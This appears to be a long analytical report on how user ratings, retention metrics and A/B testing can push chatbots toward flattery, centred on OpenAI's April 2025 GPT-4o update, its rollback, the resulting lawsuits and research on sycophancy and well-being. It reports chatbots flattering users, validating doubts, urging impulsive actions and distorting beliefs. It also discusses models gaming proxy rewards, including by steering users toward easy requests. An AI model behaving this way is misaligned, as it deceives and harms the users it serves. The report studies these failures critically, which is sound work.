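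Meta used classifiers to screen new characters, live conversations and training data for forbidden content. A character that failed any required rule could not go online, and people reviewed unclear cases. Meta also filtered identifying details out of the training data, and it released a new version only after automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Nie and colleagues report no test longer than seven days and no measure of users' well-being or dependence, so we can't tell from their results whether people were glad of the extra time they spent with the characters.

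### One score and several limits

Companies rarely base a launch on one number, but the literature on online experiments recommends an overall evaluation criterion, a single score that decides whether a change succeeded. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) defines it as a measure of user behavior, such as sessions per user, that the company assumes correlates with quality. An experiment can show that sessions went up, but it can't test the assumption that quality did too.

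Guardrail metrics limit how far a company will let other measures fall to improve its main one. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes Spotify's rule, under which a success metric has to improve and a guardrail metric has to pass a non-inferiority test, meaning the data must rule out a fall larger than a set threshold. In one example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, so a change cannot succeed just by moving people from podcasts to music.

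A test with few users can miss harm because its results are too noisy. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), a paper on launches whose tests show no clear change, proposes blocking a launch when the expected loss on a guardrail metric is too high. Under this rule, a noisy test makes a block more likely, so teams gain nothing by running a test too small to detect a problem. A central board would decide how much expected loss the company accepts in return for faster releases.

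A change that breaches a guardrail may still go ahead. In *AgentX* (2026), an automated system for improving recommender systems, such a change goes to human reviewers, who can approve it if the gain is large enough. This process is sensible when the breach is a slightly slower page, but when the guardrail protects users, it lets a profitable change override that protection.

Small permitted losses also add up. Suppose Tansy adds a guardrail that flattery may not rise by more than one percentage point over the previous version. The average rise in the earlier example, half a point per release, is within that limit, and the rule would permit a rise of twelve points over twelve releases. Comparing every candidate with one fixed version would prevent this. The guardrail also works only if someone has thought of flattery in advance and found a way to measure it.

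### Effects slower than the test

A live test lasts days or weeks, but companies care about results over quarters and years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run. Netflix found in 200 experiments that the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

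The exceptions are concentrated in a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the signals that kept clickbait down. Those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. Flattery seems closer to clickbait than to page layout, so the 95% figure may be a poor guide for chatbots. Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may have a similar problem, and their cases come from feeds, search and video.

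Retention responds especially slowly. The experts estimate that a change in social media ranking takes about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up smoothly, a seven-day test would catch about 15% of it. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that a measure of use per active person, such as Meta's depth, can also hold steady in the long run while total use falls.

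Users' responses to a feature also change over time, since they may try it because it is new or need time to get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a method that Microsoft uses to detect such changes within short tests. The method can extrapolate a trend that has started during the test, but a habit that forms over six months may not show up in the first week.

### Selection compared with a training reward

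Choosing among five candidates gives a model at most 2.3 bits of information (log₂ 5), about as much as two or three yes-or-no answers, however many people take part in the test. Han and colleagues used the heart reward to pick the best of only four answers, but they did so for every prompt in their set. Training with a reward can therefore teach a model particular phrases, while choosing between versions can only favor differences that already exist between whole models.

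Optimizing a metric weakly is less likely to break its link to the goal it stands for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a proxy may seem reliable under weak optimization and fail under stronger optimization. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the risk depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. If the gap follows a bell curve, raising the proxy brings less and less benefit, but if extreme gaps are fairly common, raising it further can harm the goal. Five similar model versions are unlikely to include an extreme case, though many rounds of selection can move a model far from where the proxy was reliable.

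Selection is also slower. Meta released versions 8 to 15 about a month apart, while Cursor could update its code suggestions every two hours. But a company can use A/B tests to choose training methods too, and keep using those methods for later versions. Nie and colleagues used A/B tests to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the one with 1.5% more breadth. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations, instead of older ones, increased depth by 10.6%.

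An auditor can find a reward in the training code, as with the heart model and its weight. Tansy's code mentions helpfulness and safety but not retention. Evidence that the company selected for retention would be in the launch records, and only if it had kept the results of the candidates it rejected.

### What live tests catch

Defenders of live testing can point to version 12, which the reward model scored very highly but which did worse with users. Without an A/B test, Meta might have kept training in the same direction.

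A second Meta team tested how far offline scores can replace live ones. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user of a Meta assistant would start another session within six hours. They ran each candidate model on 4,832 fixed conversations and compared its average score with that of the version in use. In eight later experiments with 113 comparisons, the raw score gave 72 confident predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction. All 31 came from comparisons between models of different capability levels.

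A corrected score, which also took the capability level and other information into account, made 75 confident predictions, of which 58 were right and none were in the wrong direction. The correction did not clearly help when the models had the same capability level. Li and colleagues use the score to decide which training checkpoints and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to test live, much as Han and colleagues proposed screening releases with their heart model. They still rely on randomized experiments for launches. Such screening spares users some bad versions. It also lets a company choose among many more candidates than its live traffic would allow, which makes selection for engagement stronger.

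A live test can favor the worse model because a model's answers affect what users ask for next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the weaker one on 30%. The better model's first drafts are so good that most users go on to ask for something difficult. Its average success rate over two requests is 81%, against 87% for the weaker model, so a live test would favor the weaker one. An offline comparison on identical prompts would rank them correctly. By the same logic, a model can improve its live score by steering people toward easy requests.

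Live tests are good at showing what users do in the first week, including things engineers did not foresee. They protect users from a bad model that drives them away quickly, but not from one they like at first. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released the flattering GPT-4o update after a favorable A/B test.

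## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing a new version on April 24, and all users had it by the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality."

Complaints about flattery started almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who, as a joke, proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal. ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to it than they realized. More worryingly, by OpenAI's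 own description, the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, a change that needs no retraining and so takes effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had been live for four or five days in a product with 500 million weekly users.

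OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, of April 29, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The much longer post of May 2 covers the training, the checks before launch and the decision to go ahead.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them in one model. The April version combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

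The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's two posts don't quite agree on how new this was. The first describes ratings as a routine part of how the company teaches its models to behave, while the second describes the reward as new in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in some other way, such as to choose examples for fine-tuning, but neither post explains this.

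OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it does not say what that signal is. Small changes can have this effect together even if each one passes its own test. Suppose Tansy's primary reward puts a frank answer 0.10 ahead of a flattering one. A thumbs reward moves the balance 0.04 toward the flattering answer, memory moves it another 0.04, and newer training data moves it 0.03. Any one of these changes leaves the frank answer ahead by at least 0.06, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.01. Engineers who tested each change separately and recorded only which answer won would not see that the margin had shrunk each time.

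Memory lets ChatGPT draw on what a user has told it before. OpenAI had seen this worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An ablation, in which engineers retrain the model with one change left out and measure the difference, would show which change increased the flattery. Because the changes may interact, a full comparison of three of them takes eight models, one for each combination. OpenAI reports no ablation in either post, and it published the second only four days after it began the rollback. Its explanation is plausible and comes from people who could see the training data, but outsiders can't check it or tell how much flattery would have remained without the thumbs reward.

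### What each check missed

OpenAI ran the update through its usual checks before launch. The table sets out what it has said about each.

| Check | What it looked for | What happened in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill in mathematics, coding and chat, as well as personality | Results generally looked good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing | Whether the model feels helpful and respectful to expert staff | Some testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off |
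| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | They could block a launch, but they did not cover flattery of ordinary users |
| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the most advanced models | OpenAI does not say whether it ran them on this update |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |

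OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its Model Spec discouraged it, and staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and mirroring (the model's tendency to echo the user), but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A simple test for sycophancy is to ask the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and count how often the answer follows the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

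The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve.

OpenAI had good numbers, but a few expert testers had subjective doubts about the model. The company launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. In its May post, it said this was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed something its other measures had missed.

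### The candidate called HH

The New York Times account is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Unlike OpenAI's version, it describes a metric and a competition between candidates.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained in a slightly different way. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

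OpenAI's post mentions only "usage patterns" among the things it measured in such tests. The claim that it measured the daily return rate is more specific, and it fits what the company says about itself. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial among staff who cared mainly about impressive research. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company paid attention to returning users because coming back shows that people find ChatGPT useful.

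HH is thus probably a real case of selection by retention, the second of the three routes by which a metric can shape a model. The reports omit how large HH's lead was, how long the test ran and how the other candidates behaved. Users also preferred HH's answers, so it might have been chosen even if nobody had measured how often they came back.

### Millions of choices a day

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, December 2025) describes an older part of GPT-4o's training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same message and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal that people involved called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization." The blog ziyunli reproduces the article's passages on training.

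Before GPT-4o's release, versions trained heavily on such signals did not improve much on internal tests of subjects like science and reasoning. But the finished model was so popular with users that engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates. Some employees had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

Head-to-head choices avoid some of the problems with hearts, but the chatbot is still flattering the person who chooses. If OpenAI used both LUPO and the thumbs reward in the April version, two of the three measures in its A/B test, ratings and side-by-side preferences, were also training signals. Only usage patterns would have been separate from training, and according to the Times, those also favored HH.

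### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the newspapers agree that the company gave user approval too much influence in training, and that it followed favorable user tests over the doubts of some staff. They disagree on three points that affect what to fix.

OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed it outside the formal testing. OpenAI mainly needed a better test if nobody had identified the problem. But if a responsible team identified it and managers launched anyway, a test would help only if its result could stop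 a launch.

The accounts also describe the cause differently. In its May post, OpenAI blames several changes in combination. In the Times account, teams examined HH's ingredients after the rollback and found one cause, too much training weight on the exchanges users liked. OpenAI's first post is closer to the Times account. If the Times is right, the remedy is to give user approval less weight, but if the combination was the cause, OpenAI also has to test changes together, since separate tests can miss the problem.

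The third disagreement concerns the model that OpenAI restored. In its second post, the company said that users were back on a version with "more balanced responses." This was GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it anyway because going back to an earlier version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Decoder reports that the restored model remained sycophantic.

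GG, the March version, complicates OpenAI's explanation. If the thumbs reward first arrived with the April update, it can't account for GG's flattery. Altman and other executives were also receiving emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The use of head-to-head choices in earlier updates would explain both, and would mean that a longer trend became too obvious to ignore in April. This explanation is inferred from two separate newspaper reports, and neither the newspapers nor OpenAI has published a test of it.

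### Was retention ever a training reward?

None of these accounts describes the rate at which users return as a reward in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as a test result and a measure of the product's success. The Decoder took their Times report to suggest that OpenAI had systematically optimized ChatGPT for maximum user retention. If "optimized" refers to training, the report doesn't support that claim, because its evidence is about choosing between finished versions.

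OpenAI has publicly confirmed the thumbs reward, whereas the account of LUPO comes from the Journal's sources, who were involved in the training. Retention could still have influenced the reward indirectly, if engineers reused the training recipes of versions that people came back to. The Journal reported that success with users led engineers to keep relying on user signals, which is consistent with this, but it didn't say that success meant retention.

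### What OpenAI promised

On April 29, OpenAI said it would change how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." It also promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, let more users test models before launch, and offer several default personalities.

Its promises of May 2 were mostly about the launch process. The most important was to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and A/B tests look good. The company also said it would:

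- add sycophancy tests to its launch checks;
- sometimes run an extra "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI added the last item because it had not proactively announced the April update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle, and users had to work out for themselves what had changed. The company concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch. It also realized how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said had been much less common a year earlier.

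OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on ratings. It called the thumbs signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The second post does not repeat the plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction, which would have required a way to measure it. An obvious measure is whether people come back. According to the Times, HH did well on that, at least during the test, so using daily returns instead of thumbs would have led OpenAI to launch the same model.

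The commitment to block launches is the strongest of the promises because it addresses the decision that went wrong. But OpenAI set no thresholds for it and did not say who would decide when testers' judgments conflict with the metrics. Outsiders would know the commitment was being kept only if the company disclosed that it had held back a candidate model that users liked.

OpenAI's staff had a similar disagreement that spring over a study by OpenAI and researchers at MIT. The study had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers proposed nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the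 product team. OpenAI didn't take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The skeptics had a point, since troubled people may use chatbots more. But a reminder to take a break is an easy precaution, and the company had launched HH on evidence not much stronger.

### GPT-5 and the "code red"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

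Many users disliked the change. Some said that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman announced that paying customers could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch its usage before deciding when to retire it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI had received complaints about too much warmth in the spring, and now it was receiving complaints about too little.

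In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Around the same time, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and OpenAI let users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly."

On December 1, Altman raised the alert to "code red." In his memo, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). AP, citing the Wall Street Journal, listed speed, reliability and personalization as the areas that needed work. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI was to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

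Altman's memo also referred to user signals, which the Journal identified as the kind of data that had made GPT-4o so popular. About seven months after the rollback, OpenAI again planned to use them to win users. This would not necessarily repeat its mistake, since OpenAI now had sycophancy tests to add to its launch checks, and user signals can teach a model to get to the point faster as well as to flatter. The memo is known only through press reports, which don't say what limit, if any, Altman set on the use of these signals.

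Personalization, another of the memo's priorities, was also a possible source of flattery. The Journal explains that ChatGPT can draw on summaries of past conversations and stored facts about a user, and can mirror the user's tone. If it has stored details of a user's quarrel with a sister, for example, it can use them to take the user's side much more convincingly.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to another Wall Street Journal report, relayed by The Decoder, officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. According to the same report, GPT-4o helped produce big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

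The 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity because only paying customers had been able to choose it since August. Estimates of its remaining users range from about 100,000 a day to several hundred thousand. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. Some users tried to rebuild the model themselves through the developer interface, where it remained available, and business customers kept access to it in custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

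### The incident in court

Lawsuits have since used the April update as evidence of how OpenAI designs its products. In a wrongful-death case reported by Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that the company "deliberately engineered" GPT-4o to be emotionally expressive and sycophantic, and that it instructed the chatbot not to challenge false premises and to remain engaged even in conversations about self-harm. Such an instruction would be a written rule, which could produce the behavior without any metric.

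By February 2026 a California judge had ordered 13 cases to proceed together. They involve users who killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and in at least one case a user killed someone else. More cases followed in June. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage engagement and sycophantic conversations, and that this led to a user's death. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims that the company built the model to maximize engagement, and quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that the model had "skewed" toward overly supportive answers.

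The quotation is not enough to prove the plaintiffs' claim about the purpose of GPT-4o as a whole. OpenAI was explaining one update that was live for less than a week, and it described the flattery as unintended. The reports about LUPO and GG are stronger evidence for the plaintiffs, because they suggest that the tendency predated the April update and that some employees had warned about it. But they do not establish that OpenAI wanted its users to become dependent.

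State governments have also sued. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and Altman, alleges that the memory feature, which was on by default, drew users into more engagement. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief," so the allegation still needs evidence. On October 14 eight more states sued separately, with the same lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulated users to raise engagement. Texas then filed its own suit, as Law360 reported in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

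In the lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, OpenAI says the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot compare them with the quoted parts.

Internal documents could settle more questions than the complaints do. In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for material on subjects including user engagement and retention, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Ynetnews reported in *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* that the request also covers sycophancy. The most useful records would be the test results for every candidate that competed with HH and the reward weights used to train those candidates.

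## What ratings and return visits measure

According to the New York Times, HH, the GPT-4o candidate that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, had done well in tests of user preferences and return visits. The results may have been accurate, but the tests didn't measure whether the chatbot was good for its users.

Ratings measure whether a user likes an answer when she reads it, and retention measures whether she comes back. A company might also want to know whether she is glad, on reflection, that she used the chatbot, which takes a survey, and whether using it made her better off. That benefit depends on what happens in her life, such as whether she passes an exam, rather than on her opinion of the chatbot, so it usually has to be measured outside the chat.

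### Where the four come apart

| Case | Likes it now | Comes back | Endorses it later | Is better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor whose pupils pass and leave | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tool that halves the time a job takes | Yes | Yes, for less time | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor who gives unwelcome news | Often not | Perhaps not | Usually | Yes, if the patient acts on it |
| A companion for a lonely user | Yes | Daily | Often | Unclear |

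Tansy's 30-day retention counts a pupil who passes after three weeks as a loss and one who is still struggling in the fifth week as a success. The time-saving tool mainly affects the message count. If a new version of Tansy finishes each job in half as many messages and users bring the same jobs, the average falls from 40 messages a week to 20. The count could also rise, because some users will bring more jobs when each one is quicker, but users benefit in both cases.

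Suppose a user asks Tansy about a mole that has changed shape. One answer urges her to see a doctor this week, and another tells her most moles are harmless. The reassuring answer may well get more thumbs-ups. If a doctor later finds something, she will be grateful for the blunt answer, but she will have given her rating months earlier.

Companion chatbots are the hardest case. A lonely user may like the conversations, return every day and say that they help. Whether she is better off depends partly on whether the conversations add to her time with other people or replace it, and we can't tell which from her usage record.

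### A model of a user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the gap between what people do and what they want. Their opening example is a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether to refill it, since the guest may love chips or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that what they do shows what they want. The problem would therefore exist even if nobody profited from attention.

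The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. She consumes a series of items, which for a chatbot would be answers. After each one, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, she continues without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. For each item she consumes, she gives up W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing.

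A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, she gains v − W per item. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. The averages are

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. The table applies the formulas to invented versions of Tansy, with W set to 1.

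| Version | p | q | v | Answers per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| More tempting | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 7 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Quicker | 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Too tempting | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The more tempting version and the more interesting one both lengthen the visit from five answers to seven, so an A/B test that counted answers would not distinguish them. But the more tempting version reduces the value of the visit to zero, while the more interesting one raises it by 40%. The quicker version, the time-saving tool from the earlier table, shortens the visit by 60% and doubles its value.

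Content that is hard to put down may also be worth more, so temptation is not always bad. Suppose that v starts at 1.4 and rises by 0.08 each time p rises by 0.1. The net value then rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when p is about 0.84. Over that whole range, the visit lengthens from five answers to about ten. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that on a path like this, engagement is highest where the user gains nothing. If p rises any further, she quits, so the company would see steady growth followed by sudden departures.

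Return visits are better evidence than long visits in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. A user who comes back expects the visit to be worth at least as much as the alternative, but her return doesn't show how much more.

Even this holds only if the user estimates the value of a visit correctly and using the product doesn't change what she needs later. Kleinberg and colleagues note that formal models of addiction include such changes but theirs does not. They also treat the reflective self's wishes as the user's true interests, so in their model what she endorses is always what benefits her. With a chatbot that gives advice, the two can differ, since a person may remain glad of bad advice.

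### Why people rate agreement highly

People might prefer a flattering answer because they can't tell that it is wrong, or because they enjoy hearing that they are right. Experiments have found evidence for both.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model that correctly predicted 71.3% of the judgments not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. Its effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful answers.

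The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

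This was a hard test because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the false beliefs themselves, so their mistakes show how often a persuasive answer fools people rather than how much people like agreement.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants judged answers about their own conduct. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing chatbot compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

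| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who read an agreeing reply liked it more and were more likely to want to return, but they were less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply.

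In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People rated the supposed AI lower and were less keen to return to it, but its reply influenced their judgment just as much. A low rating therefore does not mean an answer had little effect.

There was no neutral chatbot, so the figures compare an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat everything the user did as unjustified. They had also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some people who became more willing to apologize for their own conduct may have had little to apologize for, so the imagined disputes are better evidence of harm. Participants stated their intention to return just after the conversation, and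 nobody checked whether they did.

Participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. They apparently valued the agreeing chatbot as an honest judge, so many would probably have endorsed their use of it if asked. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy. The researchers told participants that the chatbot's stance had been fixed in advance, but only after asking them about returning.

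*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users rated conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions more favorably than average. When Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgments or actions, ratings were well below average, but when it had distorted the user's picture of reality, they were above average. This is some evidence that people give lower ratings when they notice a problem. A user who regrets sending an angry message knows that something went wrong, but a user who has come to believe something false usually does not. However, the signs used to identify distorted actions may themselves include complaints, which would make the low ratings unsurprising.

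### The study of 981 daily users

The best-known evidence on heavy use is the study by OpenAI and MIT that divided OpenAI's staff in spring 2025. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

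People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialized less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more compulsive use, even after adjustment for their starting scores. The coefficient was 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale of 1 to 4, and 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a scale of 1 to 5. If these are per minute of daily use, as the paper's plots suggest, ten extra minutes a day was associated with 0.3 points more loneliness and 1 point more dependence.

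Fang and colleagues did not assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot, so this is a correlation. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for someone whose relationship ends in the second week and who may then talk to the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the slight average declines in loneliness and socializing over the month.

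In the randomized part of the study, by contrast, people with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, yet reported less emotional dependence than text users for the same amount of use. So the version people used most was not obviously the worst for them. But this comparison leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking longer.

The study also provides little evidence about voluntary return. Participants were told to use ChatGPT every day, and according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they received $100 for completing the study. Only their use beyond the required five minutes was voluntary. An experiment could test for cause by giving a random half of heavy users a daily limit and comparing the two halves a few months later.

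### Return and well-being in the same study

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time and recorded their continued use and well-being. More intensive interaction at the start was associated with 1.95 times the odds of still using the chatbot at follow-up. Using it as a companion or confiding in it made no clear difference to those odds. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for at least part of the link. A retention metric would count these users as successes. People chose their own level of use, so those whose social lives were already shrinking may have been the ones who stayed.

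Studies can overstate a chatbot's benefit if they count only the people who keep using it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each of seven daily sessions with a companion chatbot, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group, whose loneliness also fell. But the analysis covered only participants who completed all seven days. If people who got nothing out of the sessions dropped out, the average makes the chatbot look better than it was. A company's survey of only its active users would be biased in the same way.

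*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting a randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, that includes everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it. Positive feelings and the sense of belonging developed better among students with the app than in the control group. In a trial like this, pupils who had passed and left would count in the tutor's favor.

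### Would long-term satisfaction be better?

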